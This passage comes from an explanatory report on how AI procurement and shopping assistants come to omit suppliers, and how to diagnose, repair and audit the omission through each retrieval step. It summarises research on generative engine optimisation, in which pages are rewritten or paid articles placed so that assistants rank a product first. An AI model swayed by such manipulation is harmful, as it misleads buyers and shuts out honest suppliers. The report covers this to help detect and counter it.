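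Surface rates only partly answer the question about visibility, because buyers may find the shop in other ways. The cause of an absence is harder to establish. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that may pull a platform away from independent advice, and notes that outsiders often can't tell whether prominence reflects relevance, payment or steering. A language model may favour some options without having any such objective. Song and colleagues trained three small models by rewarding them for picking the better of two products, and made one invented website the source of the better product 80% of the time. When the models later compared equally good products, they used the site as a shortcut and chose its product 70–75% of the time.

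Evidence from Amazon shows why harm needs its own test. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers. It estimates that removing the brands lowers consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4%. Moving the brands down the search results didn't benefit consumers either, because some shoppers prefer them and benefit from finding them quickly. Amazon's brands had ranked higher than similar products in the 2023 study, yet correcting for this wouldn't have helped the average shopper. (Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the research was complete.) Rival sellers may still lose from such a ranking, but consumer surplus doesn't measure their losses.

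### How sellers' reactions can reverse the verdict

What would have happened otherwise depends on whether sellers would have behaved differently. Franck and Peitz distinguish a comparison that holds prices and other conditions fixed from one that lets sellers adapt to a new ranking rule. They warn that the two can give opposite results.

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant names only the cheapest adequate shops. The four listed shops charge \$900 for a valve body worth \$1,000 to the manufacturer, so it gains \$100 per order. The fifth shop charges \$1,050 for a better one worth \$1,200, so the manufacturer would gain \$150 per order there. If prices stay fixed, the fifth shop's absence costs the manufacturer \$50 per order.

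Now suppose the assistant ranks by quality and ignores price. Cutting prices no longer wins a place on the list, so the listed shops raise theirs to \$960 and the fifth shop raises its price to \$1,130. The manufacturer's best available gain falls from \$100 to \$70, so it was better off under the rule that excluded the fifth shop.

The example assumes that buyers consider only the shops on the list, and other assumptions can lead to different conclusions. *The Limits of Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a model in which buyers can continue searching at a cost. In that model, giving quality more weight makes further searching more attractive, and sellers respond by keeping their prices the same or lowering them.

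Evidence from Amazon suggests that price reactions can be small. Amazon's own brands lost about ten rank positions after the EU designated it a "gatekeeper" platform in September 2023, but Reimers and Waldfogel report that the brands' prices didn't change relative to those of other products. In the field experiment, other sellers' price increases accounted for only about a tenth of the consumer loss. Machine shops that price every job separately might react faster. Sellers can also adapt their wording. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a product's description once, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. A new rule could therefore reward better descriptions instead of better machining.

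These reactions matter when the deployer is judging a general rule, but much less when it is judging a factual error about one supplier. For example, correcting the fifth shop's state in the database gives nobody a reason to raise prices.

### If leaving options out is the service

A defender of the assistant could say that buyers use it because it leaves most options out. Franck and Peitz agree that an unfiltered list is generally not a useful benchmark, since selecting and ordering options is part of what a platform provides.

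A fair test would compare the assistant's list with another list of the same length. The deployer could use the existing assistant for a random half of its requests. For the other half, it could draw four names from all the shops that blind judges had found suitable. It could then compare the quotes from the two halves. If the assistant's lists brought clearly better offers, that would largely answer the complaint from the absent shops as a group. It wouldn't excuse leaving out a shop because of a wrong address, since that is a mistake rather than a judgement about fit.

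If the two sets of quotes were equally good, the defence would fail, because rotating the names would serve the buyer just as well as naming the same four shops every time. But the buyer would also have lost nothing, so whether the absence was unjustified would depend on whether suppliers have a claim to be considered even when the buyer does just as well without them, and measurement can't settle that.

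## Finding the step at which an option is lost

The pump manufacturer can usually find out why its assistant left out the fifth shop. A shop can drop out at any step between the database and the finished answer, and each step needs a different fix. A deployer with logs can work through the steps in order, rerunning the original questions and changing one thing at a time.

### The order of the tests

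| Question | Test | What the result means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the shop in the index? | Look up its exact name with all filters off | No record: the assistant has no access to the shop's data. A record that disappears when the filters go back on: one of its fields is wrong, or the shop isn't eligible |
| Does the rewritten query still describe the need? | Search with the buyer's own words | If the shop now appears, the rewriting lost it |
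| Can the search reach the record? | Replace approximate search with exact search | If only exact search finds the shop, the index is at fault |
| Is the shop in the top k? | Raise k until it appears | A rank just below the cutoff is a near miss. A rank near the bottom points to the record's text or the embedding |
| Does it survive reranking? | Compare its rank before and after, then bypass the reranker | If it drops sharply, the reranker lost it |
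| Does the model read it and drop it? | Put the record directly in the prompt | If the model names the shop, the loss is earlier. If not, the model would drop it even after a perfect search |
| Does the list length cut it? | Ask for ten names instead of four | If the shop comes fifth or sixth, it narrowly lost to the shops above it |

The name lookup should use an ordinary database or keyword search, because a search by meaning for "Precision Machining" could return dozens of other machine shops and miss the one with that name. The lookup also has to cover the search index, because a shop can be in the supplier database but missing from an index last built before the shop joined.

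The search steps usually return the same results when the query and index don't change, so one rerun per question is enough. The model's answers vary, so the last two tests need repeated runs.

Putting the record in the prompt is useful even if the shop never got past the search, because a shop can have several problems and the first hides the rest. The test assumes that a model can pick out a relevant record from a few dozen. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 46 short documents and 1,000 simple questions in a single prompt, and the model found the right documents for every question. Supplier records are longer and messier, but if a model skips one record out of ten, the reason is probably not that it couldn't find the record.

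A supplier testing a public assistant can only roughly identify the step at which it is lost. It can ask about its business by name, ask for a longer list, and paste its own description into the question. If the assistant describes the supplier and cites the supplier's website, the assistant's search can reach the site, and the problem is probably in how the assistant ranks or chooses options.

### Records the assistant can't get

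The simplest failures are in the source data, before any AI is involved. A supplier's record may list the wrong state, an expired certificate or a machine the shop sold years ago. The name lookup still finds such a record, so the tester has to compare each field with evidence from the shop itself. Marketplaces often depend on product feeds, files in which sellers list their products, prices and stock. If a seller never sends one, or an old feed still marks an item as out of stock, the assistant may be unable to offer the seller's product.

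On the open web, the equivalent failure is a blocked crawler. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, or set their servers to refuse them. A shop may have done this by accident, for instance with a security setting meant to stop spam. It can check the file and look in its server logs for visits from the assistant's crawler. If the logs show no visits, or only refused ones, that would explain why the assistant never cites the site, although the assistant could still learn about the shop from a directory.

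Sometimes the marketplace makes this decision and the seller has no say. Amazon has been in a public dispute with the AI search company Perplexity since November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the order out on August 4.

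Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet runs on the shopper's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon's claims against Perplexity under federal and Californian computer crime law were unlikely to succeed on that record. They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10.

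The dispute continues in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that by September 21 Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The August ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon can still restrict them in its terms of service. The ruling's reasoning also doesn't obviously extend to a crawler that runs on an AI company's own servers and contacts Amazon directly.

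If a seller lists its products only on Amazon, a block of this kind can remove all of them from an outside assistant's choices, however well they fit the request. A seller can test for this by comparing products it lists only on Amazon with similar ones it also lists on its own website. If the assistant finds only the second group, blocked access is a likely cause.

### Blind spots in embedding search

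If the record is present and correct, and the query describes the need, the next step to check is the embedding search, which can rank a relevant record far down the list because of its wording.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models on pairs of texts that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. The models ranked texts higher if they were short, put the key fact at the start, repeated the name in the question, or spelled it exactly as the question did. In a test that combined these biases, one text repeated the name but didn't contain the answer, and the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. Even the best models ranked the text with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. The texts were contrived and the models are now fairly old, but the same pattern could occur in a supplier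 database. A long brochure that mentions stainless valve bodies on page six could rank below a two-line entry that repeats "machine shop" three times. A tester can check for this by moving the relevant sentence to the top of the record in a test copy and searching again.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how often an embedding search misses a given item across many queries. Their Retrieval Probability Score is the share of an item's related queries that return it in the top k:

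$$\text{RPS}_k(x) \approx \frac{1}{|T_x|} \sum_{t \in T_x} \text{Hit}_k(x, t)$$

Here $T_x$ is the set of queries related to item $x$, and $\text{Hit}_k(x,t)$ is 1 if query $t$ returns $x$ among the first $k$ results and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.2 means that one in five related queries returns the item among the first $k$ results.

The items were people, places and things with English Wikipedia pages. The related queries came from Wikidata, a database of facts that links, for example, a particular St. Martin's Church to Romanesque architecture. The article on Romanesque architecture was therefore a query that should find the church. For each query, the test ranked the church against 799 randomly chosen items that had no direct link to the query, and counted a hit if the church placed in the top 50.

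Picking at random would score 50/800, or about 0.06. Contriever, a widely used embedding model, averaged about 0.11, which is only slightly better than chance even though the competitors were supposed to be irrelevant. ReasonIR, a newer model trained for harder searches, did much better but still had blind spots.

The low figure for Contriever probably overstates how badly it works in practice. Contriever normally produces an embedding by averaging over a whole passage, but this test averaged over only the words of the item's name in the passage. Many Wikidata links are also loose, and few people searching for Romanesque architecture want one particular church.

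Blind spots are partly predictable, which is the more useful finding for a deployer. Taghavi and colleagues trained small statistical models to estimate an item's score from its embedding alone, without running searches. Across eight embedding models, the predictions correlated with the measured scores at about 0.65 to 0.80. The predictors also placed 66–80% of items in the correct band (low, middle or high). The top of that range comes from Contriever and overstates how well the method works, because most of Contriever's items are in the low band. Its predictor correctly identified only about half of a band's items, on average across the three bands.

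The score transfers easily to suppliers, as the rate at which retrieval surfaces a supplier for queries about needs it can meet. The prediction method should transfer too, but a deployer would have to train a separate predictor for each embedding model, using suppliers with measured scores. The deployer could then check the riskiest new records first.

These numbers don't carry over to procurement. Machine shops resemble one another far more than a random Wikipedia article resembles an article about a church, which makes it harder to single out a particular shop. But a buyer's request for a stainless valve body describes what the buyer wants much more directly than an encyclopedia article does.

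Another quick test is to change the embedding model. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) notes that different models make different documents easy to find for the same queries. If the fifth shop appears with a second model, its record is probably adequate and the first model is failing to retrieve it. Because results depend on the model, a routine upgrade could also drop a shop that buyers used to find.

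### Records that are almost nobody's neighbour

Blind spots are partly due to geometry. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines $N_k(x)$ as the number of other points in a set that have the point $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k(x)$ is always $k$, but as the number of dimensions grows, a few points ("hubs") get very high counts and many others ("antihubs") get counts at or near zero.

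The hubs tend to be points near the centre of the data, which are somewhat closer than average to the other points. This advantage hardly matters in three dimensions, but in a hundred, distances between points become so similar that a small advantage can put the same point in many lists. With 10,000 random points, the skewness of the counts (zero for a symmetrical distribution, and high if a few points dominate) rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Hubness also tended to rise with dimension across 50 real datasets.

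Each result list has a fixed number of places, so hubs, the records that appear in many lists, push other records out. If 300 queries each return ten shops, there are 3,000 places. If ten hubs each appear in 200 lists, they take 2,000 of those places and leave the other 290 shops with an average of 3.4 appearances.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found hubness in text embeddings, which typically had 768 dimensions. Training on more data didn't reliably remove it. Four ready-made models had skewness of 6.6 to 11.5 on newsgroup posts but only about 2 on news articles and on a question-and-answer site, so a deployer can't assume its own database has the problem. The newsgroup data included 268 blank texts, and in one embedding ten of them were among the nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts. Blank supplier records could take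 up places in the same way, so they are worth checking for in any database.

These studies mostly counted how often texts are neighbours of other texts, whereas an assistant compares records with queries. *NeighborRetr* (2025) compared images with text queries and found that many images seldom reached the top 15 for any query. When the fifth shop is missing, the tester can check which records fill the top k. If the same few firms turn up for machining, catering and office cleaning, they are hubs, but hubness isn't the explanation if the results are all good machine shops.

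Some accounts describe records that no query could ever rank first, which the survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls hidden documents. They can exist if the search scores records by the dot product of the query and record embeddings, because when a record is surrounded by others with longer vectors, one of them will always score higher. Cosine similarity rules them out because every record perfectly matches its own embedding. A tester can check this by using the fifth shop's stored embedding as the query. A cosine search should return that shop first, barring exact duplicates.

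### What one embedding can't represent

Weller and colleagues proved a different limit, which concerns combinations of results. Suppose there are $n$ records, and for every possible set of $k$ records there should be some query that returns exactly that set. If the records in the set must outscore all the others by at least $2\gamma$, the number of dimensions $d$ has to satisfy

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \quad \text{so} \quad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

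Each possible set of top results needs its own query embedding, any two of these embeddings must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a space with $d$ dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a million records and the top 1,000 results, the lower bound is 3,296 dimensions, and most embeddings used for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000. With 300 machine shops and the top ten results, the lower bound is only 18. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a search of a small supplier database would fail.

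In the accompanying experiment, the researchers wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and their likes, and asked 1,000 questions such as who likes apples, each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100. With only 46 profiles, they still couldn't get every right answer into the top 20. Vectors fitted directly to this small test needed just 12 dimensions, so the models must have failed for a reason other than too few dimensions. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), a test of 33 search methods, still lists the limit as a basic weakness of most modern ones.

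Keyword search was nearly perfect on the 50,000 profiles. But when the researchers replaced the likes in the small version with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. A tester should therefore run both kinds of search on the fifth shop. If only keyword search finds it, the embedding has probably lost a specific term such as an alloy grade. The opposite result suggests that the buyer and the shop use different words.

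The theorem is a poor explanation for why one shop is always missing, because it shows only that some combinations of shops can never be returned together.

### Records the index can't reach

Comparing a query with each of millions of records is slow, so large systems use approximate search. A common method, HNSW, links each record to some of its neighbours. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) describes how the search starts at a fixed entry point, follows links to records ever closer to the query, and finishes with a limited search of the surrounding area. The search can miss a good match if it stops too soon, but widening it often fixes that.

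Widening the search doesn't help if no link leads to the record. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, found that this can happen when the system deletes a record and reuses its place, because redrawing the nearby links may remove the last one pointing to a neighbour. They repeatedly deleted and reinserted 5% of a dataset, and after about 3,000 rounds 3–4% of the records were unreachable. They give the example of an online store that the system can never recommend, even if it is the best match.

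Such faults are very rare in a newly built index, and 3,000 rounds at 5% amounts to replacing every record about 150 times. A marketplace that updates prices and stock all day might eventually reach that level of turnover, but a purchasing department probably won't. A database of 300 shops doesn't need approximate search. Unreachable records are also easy to test for. Xiao and colleagues ask the index for as many neighbours as it has records and list the ones it doesn't return.

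### When the model reads the record and drops it

If the logs show that the fifth shop's record reached the model but the answer left it out, the record's content may be weaker than the others'. If it isn't, the most likely causes are a preference for familiar names, the record's position, and the model's instructions.

Models in the skincare experiment described earlier always chose the one real brand. The tester can check for a similar preference for familiar names by replacing every shop's name in the prompt with a letter. If the fifth shop then does better, the model was favouring firms it knew from training. The tester also has to replace web addresses and names inside the text, or the model may still recognise the shops.

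To test the effect of position, the tester moves the record to the top of the results, then to the middle and the end. The mock-store experiments found large position effects for products on a page. Long prompts may add to the problem. Taghavi and colleagues cite research in which models used information less well as the prompt grew, so raising k can get the fifth shop into the prompt but not into the answer.

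The system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer or provider gives the model, may exclude a shop outright. "Prefer approved vendors" is an obvious instruction to check, but "recommend only suppliers with customer reviews" would also remove a good shop that sells to three large customers and has no reviews. The tester can take out one instruction at a time and rerun the questions. With a public assistant, the deployer may not be able to see or change the provider's instructions.

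List length belongs in this group because it also usually comes from an instruction. It needs its own test because a shop left off a list of four may have been fairly ranked fifth.

### One shop traced through every step

Suppose the manufacturer has asked 300 different questions about stainless valve bodies, all limited to Ohio, and the fifth shop has not appeared in any answer. The manufacturer's system has one record per shop. The search returns 50 records, a reranker keeps ten, and the model's answer lists four shops.

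The name lookup finds the shop's record, which lists its state as Indiana. The location filter therefore removed the shop all 300 times, which explains its absence. The tester corrects the state in a copy of the database and runs everything again.

| Stage in the corrected copy | Runs with the shop still present | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the location filter | 300 | 100% |
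| Rewritten query still describes the need | 240 | 80% |
| In the top 50 | 90 | 37.5% |
| In the top ten after reranking | 36 | 40% |
| Named in the answer | 9 | 25% |

Correcting the state would raise the mention rate from zero to only 3%, so the tester looks at the other losses.

In 60 runs, the rewritten query left out "stainless steel" and covered machining in general, and the shop never reached the top 50. Searching with the buyers' own words brought the shop into the top 50 in 24 of those runs.

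The biggest drop comes at the next step, retrieval. The search returns the shop in its top 50 for 90 of the 240 sound queries, a Retrieval Probability Score of 0.375. Picking 50 at random from the 200 shops left after the location filter would give 0.25, so the search does only a little better than chance for a shop that makes exactly this part. Exact search returns the same results, which rules out an index fault. Most of the misses are narrow, with the shop ranked between 51st and 80th in 105 of the 150. When the tester moves the sentence about valve bodies from the end of the record to the beginning, the shop reaches the top 50 for 150 queries instead of 90, so much of the problem was in how the record was written.

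The reranker kept the shop in 36 of the 90 runs. Keeping ten of the 50 records at random would preserve it in about 18, so the reranker isn't what puts the shop at a disadvantage.

The model named the shop in 9 of the remaining 36 runs, compared with about 14 if it had picked four of the ten at random. That is a little low, but the other nine had also passed the reranker and may be strong candidates. When the tester asked for eight names instead of four, the shop appeared in 27 runs, close to the 29 expected by chance, so it had often just missed the list of four.

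With all names hidden and the limit back at four, the model picks the shop in 15 runs instead of 9. It adds the shop in eight runs and drops it in two, which gives $(8-2)^2/10 = 3.6$ on McNemar's test, just below the usual threshold of 3.84. The model may favor better-known shops, but the tester would need more questions to be reasonably sure.

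## Correcting an exclusion and checking the result

An option can drop out at several steps, as the fifth shop does, so a deployer will often need several repairs, each of which addresses only one cause.

| Where the option is lost | Repair | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No record, or a wrong field | Complete or correct the record and rebuild the index | Staff time |
| Thin record | Add verified details | Inflated claims can get in |
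| One kind of search misses it | Merge keyword and embedding search | More candidates to sort |
| Just below the cutoff | Raise k, then rerank | Slower searches, and longer prompts if more records reach the model |
| Close competitors always rank in the same order | Vary the ranking between runs | Less repeatable answers |
| Never reaches the model | Reserve a place for options not yet shown | Some weaker matches |
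| Cut by the length of the list | Show how many eligible options are missing, with a link | Needs a reliable eligible set |

### Repairing the records and the search

The deployer should correct missing and wrong records first, because no later repair can make up for them. After every rebuild, it can compare its supplier register with the search index and list the shops that appear in only one.

Taghavi and colleagues built and tested a repair for thin records called ARGUS. It flags names in each document that a search is likely to miss (a predicted Retrieval Probability Score below 0.3). It then looks up each flagged name in a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and takes the two best matches. One version appends each paragraph to a separate copy of the document and indexes the copies alongside the original. In the other version, a language model writes a single new copy, with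 short explanations after the flagged names.

The researchers measured the effect with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores how close to the top a search puts the relevant results:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = 100 \times \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of a perfect ranking}}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the result at rank $i$. If only one record is relevant, a search with k = 5 scores 100 when that record ranks first, 50 when it ranks third, 39 when it ranks fifth, and zero when it ranks lower.

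The version of ARGUS that appends paragraphs raised nDCG by an average of 3.4 points at k = 5 and 4.5 points at k = 10 across eight embedding models and three collections of difficult search tasks. A gain of 3.4 points is about equal to moving a missing record up to fifth place in one query out of eleven. The version that uses a language model gained a little over half as much, and it lowered one embedding model's score on one collection from 17.9 to 16.4. Adding random Wikipedia passages hardly helped, so the content of the added text matters.

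The flagging step seems less useful. On one collection, ARGUS flagged 95% of the names for one embedding model and 57% for another, although Taghavi and colleagues describe the additions as sparse. A deployer with 300 shops may as well check every record.

ARGUS worked on general documents and names that Wikipedia covers, not on suppliers. A small machine shop has no Wikipedia page, so the extra text has to come from the shop itself, a certification register or past orders. If a language model fills the gaps, it may add a capability that the shop doesn't have.

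Taghavi and colleagues leave combined keyword and embedding search to future work, but the case for it is strong, since each kind finds records that the other misses. Averaging the ranks from the two searches may still drop a shop that one ranks third and the other ranks 180th. Taking the top 40 results from each search and sorting them with the reranker keeps that shop in.

Raising k helps when an option ranks just below the cutoff. In the worked example, most of the fifth shop's misses were narrow, so raising the first cutoff from 50 to 80 would bring the shop to the reranker in 195 runs instead of 90. If the reranker still sends only ten records to the model, the prompt doesn't get longer.

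### Giving more options a turn

Kim and Diaz varied the ranking by adding random noise to each document's search score before sorting. High-scoring documents usually stay near the top, but those with similar scores swap places. For each question, they drew 100 rankings, gave the model the top five documents from each, and compared the average quality of the answers with the quality under a fixed ranking.

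Answer quality mostly held up. The paper gives detailed results for two of its seven tasks, one using academic papers and the other news articles. When the rankings were close to random, quality fell significantly in 21 of 24 combinations of task and system. With less randomness, the only significant drop was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several systems did significantly better than with a fixed ranking. But some of the non-significant drops were as large as 0.29, so the tests could have missed real harm. Also, about 31% of the documents in the news task were useful, so a random five would usually include one. If only five of 300 shops can make a part, the same amount of noise could harm the buyer much more.

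Adding noise does little for options that the search consistently scores low. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) tested this on 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them of women, using questions such as who would be a good role model in a given field. Among the five biographies retrieved, women's received 12.5% of the exposure with the standard search and 9.4% with added noise. Reserving about half of the places for women raised their share to only 29.2%, probably because their biographies tended to fill the lower places. A method that also adjusted the order to make exposure more equal raised it to 52.3%.

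Tikoo also measured what share of the people in each answer the model had correctly cited from the retrieved text. The share was 86.5% with the standard search and 87.5% with reserved places, but only 61% with the method that equalised exposure. The study is small, with 80 trials per method and one model, and a correct citation doesn't show that someone is a good role model. Still, it suggests that reserving places preserves citation accuracy much better than forcing equal exposure.

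Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the loss of relevance directly. They estimated how strongly each position in the retrieved text affects a model's answer, then chose the most relevant documents expected to keep the answers balanced between two groups. The documents were political statements and biographies, and every question had two acceptable answers, such as a male and a female philosopher. With two retrieved biographies, the Llama model's answers went from strongly favoring men (−0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1) to nearly balanced (0.02).

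Relevance scores ranged from 0 for the least relevant selection to 1 for the most relevant. Across the four models, relevance averaged 0.85 with two biographies and 0.96 with five, although the answers were less well balanced with five. It also fell more for the biographies, most of which were of men, than for the evenly split political statements. A longer list therefore seems to include overlooked options with less loss of relevance, but the loss is greater when few suitable ones exist.

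None of these three experiments involved suppliers. The pump manufacturer could try a cautious version by reserving one of the ten records the model reads for whichever eligible shop has appeared least often. Reserving a place before the reranker runs would achieve little, because the reranker could still remove the shop. With 200 eligible shops, each would fill the reserved place about once in 190 questions. The model could still reject the shop on its merits, and the buyer would lose only the tenth-ranked record.

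Both rotation and noise make answers harder to reproduce, which is a problem for a purchasing department that has to explain its choices later. Keeping the same random order for a week and recording it mostly solves this.

The simplest repair is for the assistant to keep its ranking and state, below the four names, that 196 other shops meet the requirements, with a link to all of them. The count should come from the database, because a language model might produce a false number. Nobody appears to have measured how many buyers would follow such a link. The count also omits any shop that a filter has wrongly removed, so the page should show which filters are on and list the shops that fail only one of them, which would include the fifth shop, with Indiana in its record.

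### The supplier's own remedy

Suppliers can also act for themselves through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means rewriting or placing web content so that AI assistants will use it more. A 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice and is best known for the claim that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, traces this figure to an experiment in which a model received five documents and wrote an answer from them. After the researchers added quotations to one document, its share of the answer, weighted towards earlier passages, rose from 19.3% to 27.2%. The model already had the document, so the result doesn't show that GEO helps an assistant find a page.

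Rewriting a page can make it harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents, in which rewriting the body text reduced documents' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%.

Simple rewriting also has little effect on what the model chooses. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found significant gains in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject. The best method moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places, while putting a product first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77.

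More elaborate methods can work very well once the assistant has the page. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands, each with six versions of one product that had identical specifications and almost identical prices. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the links. The version written with CORE, a method that keeps revising a text in response to the rankings it gets, came first for 66–76% of brands, compared with 17% by chance. But when Claude read the same texts, it ranked CORE's version lowest on average, so a supplier that tunes its page for one assistant may rank lower in another. An automatic check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for unsupported or contradictory numbers, including all 80 from a method that adds statistics.

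Because an answer has limited space, one supplier's gain tends to be another's loss. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated answers based on five documents. An unrewritten document got 20.0% of the answer when none of its four rivals had been rewritten, and an average of 18.0% across tests in which zero to four of them had been. With a second model, the share fell only from 20.2% to 19.2%. A supplier that changes nothing can therefore lose visibility when its rivals rewrite their documents, and if it was already near the cutoff, even a small loss may exclude it.

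Some firms buy this help on a large scale. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced 466,357 probable paid articles to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. Many of the articles are ranked lists with the client at the top. Among the retrievable pages that nine assistants cited, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages. In a further test of eight assistants, 14 of the network's long-running clients appeared in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories.

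Tang and colleagues note that most brands can't sustain such a campaign without an agency, so firms that can't afford one generally can't run it. The study shows that paid articles reach the assistants, but not how many recommendations result, because it didn't compare clients with similar firms that hadn't paid. Clients with more articles also weren't named more often.

A deployer can reduce the reward for clever wording by collecting materials, tolerances and certificates in fixed fields and checking them against evidence. It can also instruct the model to watch for manipulation. In *E-GEO* (2025), a test of GEO in online shopping, a short clause flagging questionable content put overt manipulation at a disadvantage. However, Martinez warns that strict filters may penalise small publishers that are only describing their products.

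### Testing the old and repaired versions together

A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of a repair by including changes that would have happened anyway. Martinez describes a website study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki in which visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some pages. Visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT.

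The deployer should therefore keep a copy of the old version and run both versions in the same week, using the frozen questions from the original audit and an equal number of new ones. Both versions should use the same rule for ordering the records, since Kong and colleagues found that CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT was 73.8% with the links in one order and 93.8% in the reverse order.

Suppose 200 shops are eligible and each set has 300 questions. The results might look like this:

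| | Frozen questions: old | Frozen questions: repaired | Fresh questions: old | Fresh questions: repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never-surfaced share at retrieval | 35% | 12% | 36% | 18% |
| Never-surfaced share in answers | 70% | 52% | 71% | 60% |
| Named shops that blind judges find suitable | 92% | 91% | 92% | 90% |

The share of options that never appear in the answers falls by 18 percentage points on the frozen questions but by only 11 on the fresh ones. Some of the repair probably fits the frozen questions too closely, for instance because someone copied their wording into the records. The 11-point drop is a better guide to what buyers will see.

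The repair's effect on the quality of the matches is less certain. Each version names 1,200 shops across the fresh questions, and the share of suitable ones falls by two percentage points with the repair. The margin of error is at least 2.3 points either way, so the true change could range from a slight gain to a loss of more than four points. If the deployer had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to three points, it would need more judgments before approving the repair.

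Deployers need to re-test whenever they change the model, embedding model, instructions or index, because any of these changes can bring an exclusion back. A public assistant can also change without notice. Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which only 18% of the pages behind Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. A monthly test of perhaps 100 questions would catch the larger changes. The most useful output is a list of shops that no longer appear, which the deployer can check with new questions.

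### Handling a complaint

The fifth shop can't complain about the assistant if it doesn't know the assistant exists. For it to complain, the manufacturer would have to mention the assistant on its supplier registration page, give a contact address, and let each shop see its own record.

The complaint can be short. The shop submits its trading names and web address, the need it can meet, and evidence such as a certificate or a drawing of a similar part. It should also give a few requests it expects to match. If the assistant is public, dated copies of its answers help. The shop shouldn't have to prove that the assistant left it out, since only the deployer has the logs.

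The deployer first checks whether the shop is eligible. If it is, the deployer reruns the frozen questions for that need, adds the shop's own requests as a separate group, and checks each step from the index to the answer. It should test the current version and, if possible, the version in use when the shop was missing. That requires stored questions, answers, retrieved results, settings and dates. After a repair, the deployer reruns the questions.

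The reply should tell the shop:

- whether it was eligible, and if not, which requirement it failed
- how many questions and runs the test used, and in how many the shop was retrieved, mentioned and recommended
- the step at which it dropped out, and any record field responsible
- what the deployer changed, and the result of the re-test

The deployer can withhold rivals' prices, buyers' exact questions and the details of the scoring, because suppliers could use them to tailor their records to get selected. Sometimes the accurate reply to a shop is that the system works and the shop usually comes fifth or sixth. This is still useful, because the shop learns that it is competing and roughly how far behind it is.

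Complaints come mostly from firms with the time to make them, so when the deployer confirms a fault, it should check other records for the same problem. If a typing error put the fifth shop in Indiana, comparing the state and zip code in every record may reveal similar errors affecting shops that never complained.

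## What competition law has decided about rankings that harm rivals

A supplier whose complaint to the deployer fails may wonder whether the exclusion is illegal. Regulators and courts have dealt with harmful rankings since the 1980s, and some of the firms responsible have had to pay very large sums. But nearly all of these cases involve self-preferencing, in which a platform treats its own products or services better than those of rivals. The pump manufacturer's assistant has no machine shop of its own to promote, so the fifth shop can't rely directly on these precedents.

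### Airline reservation screens

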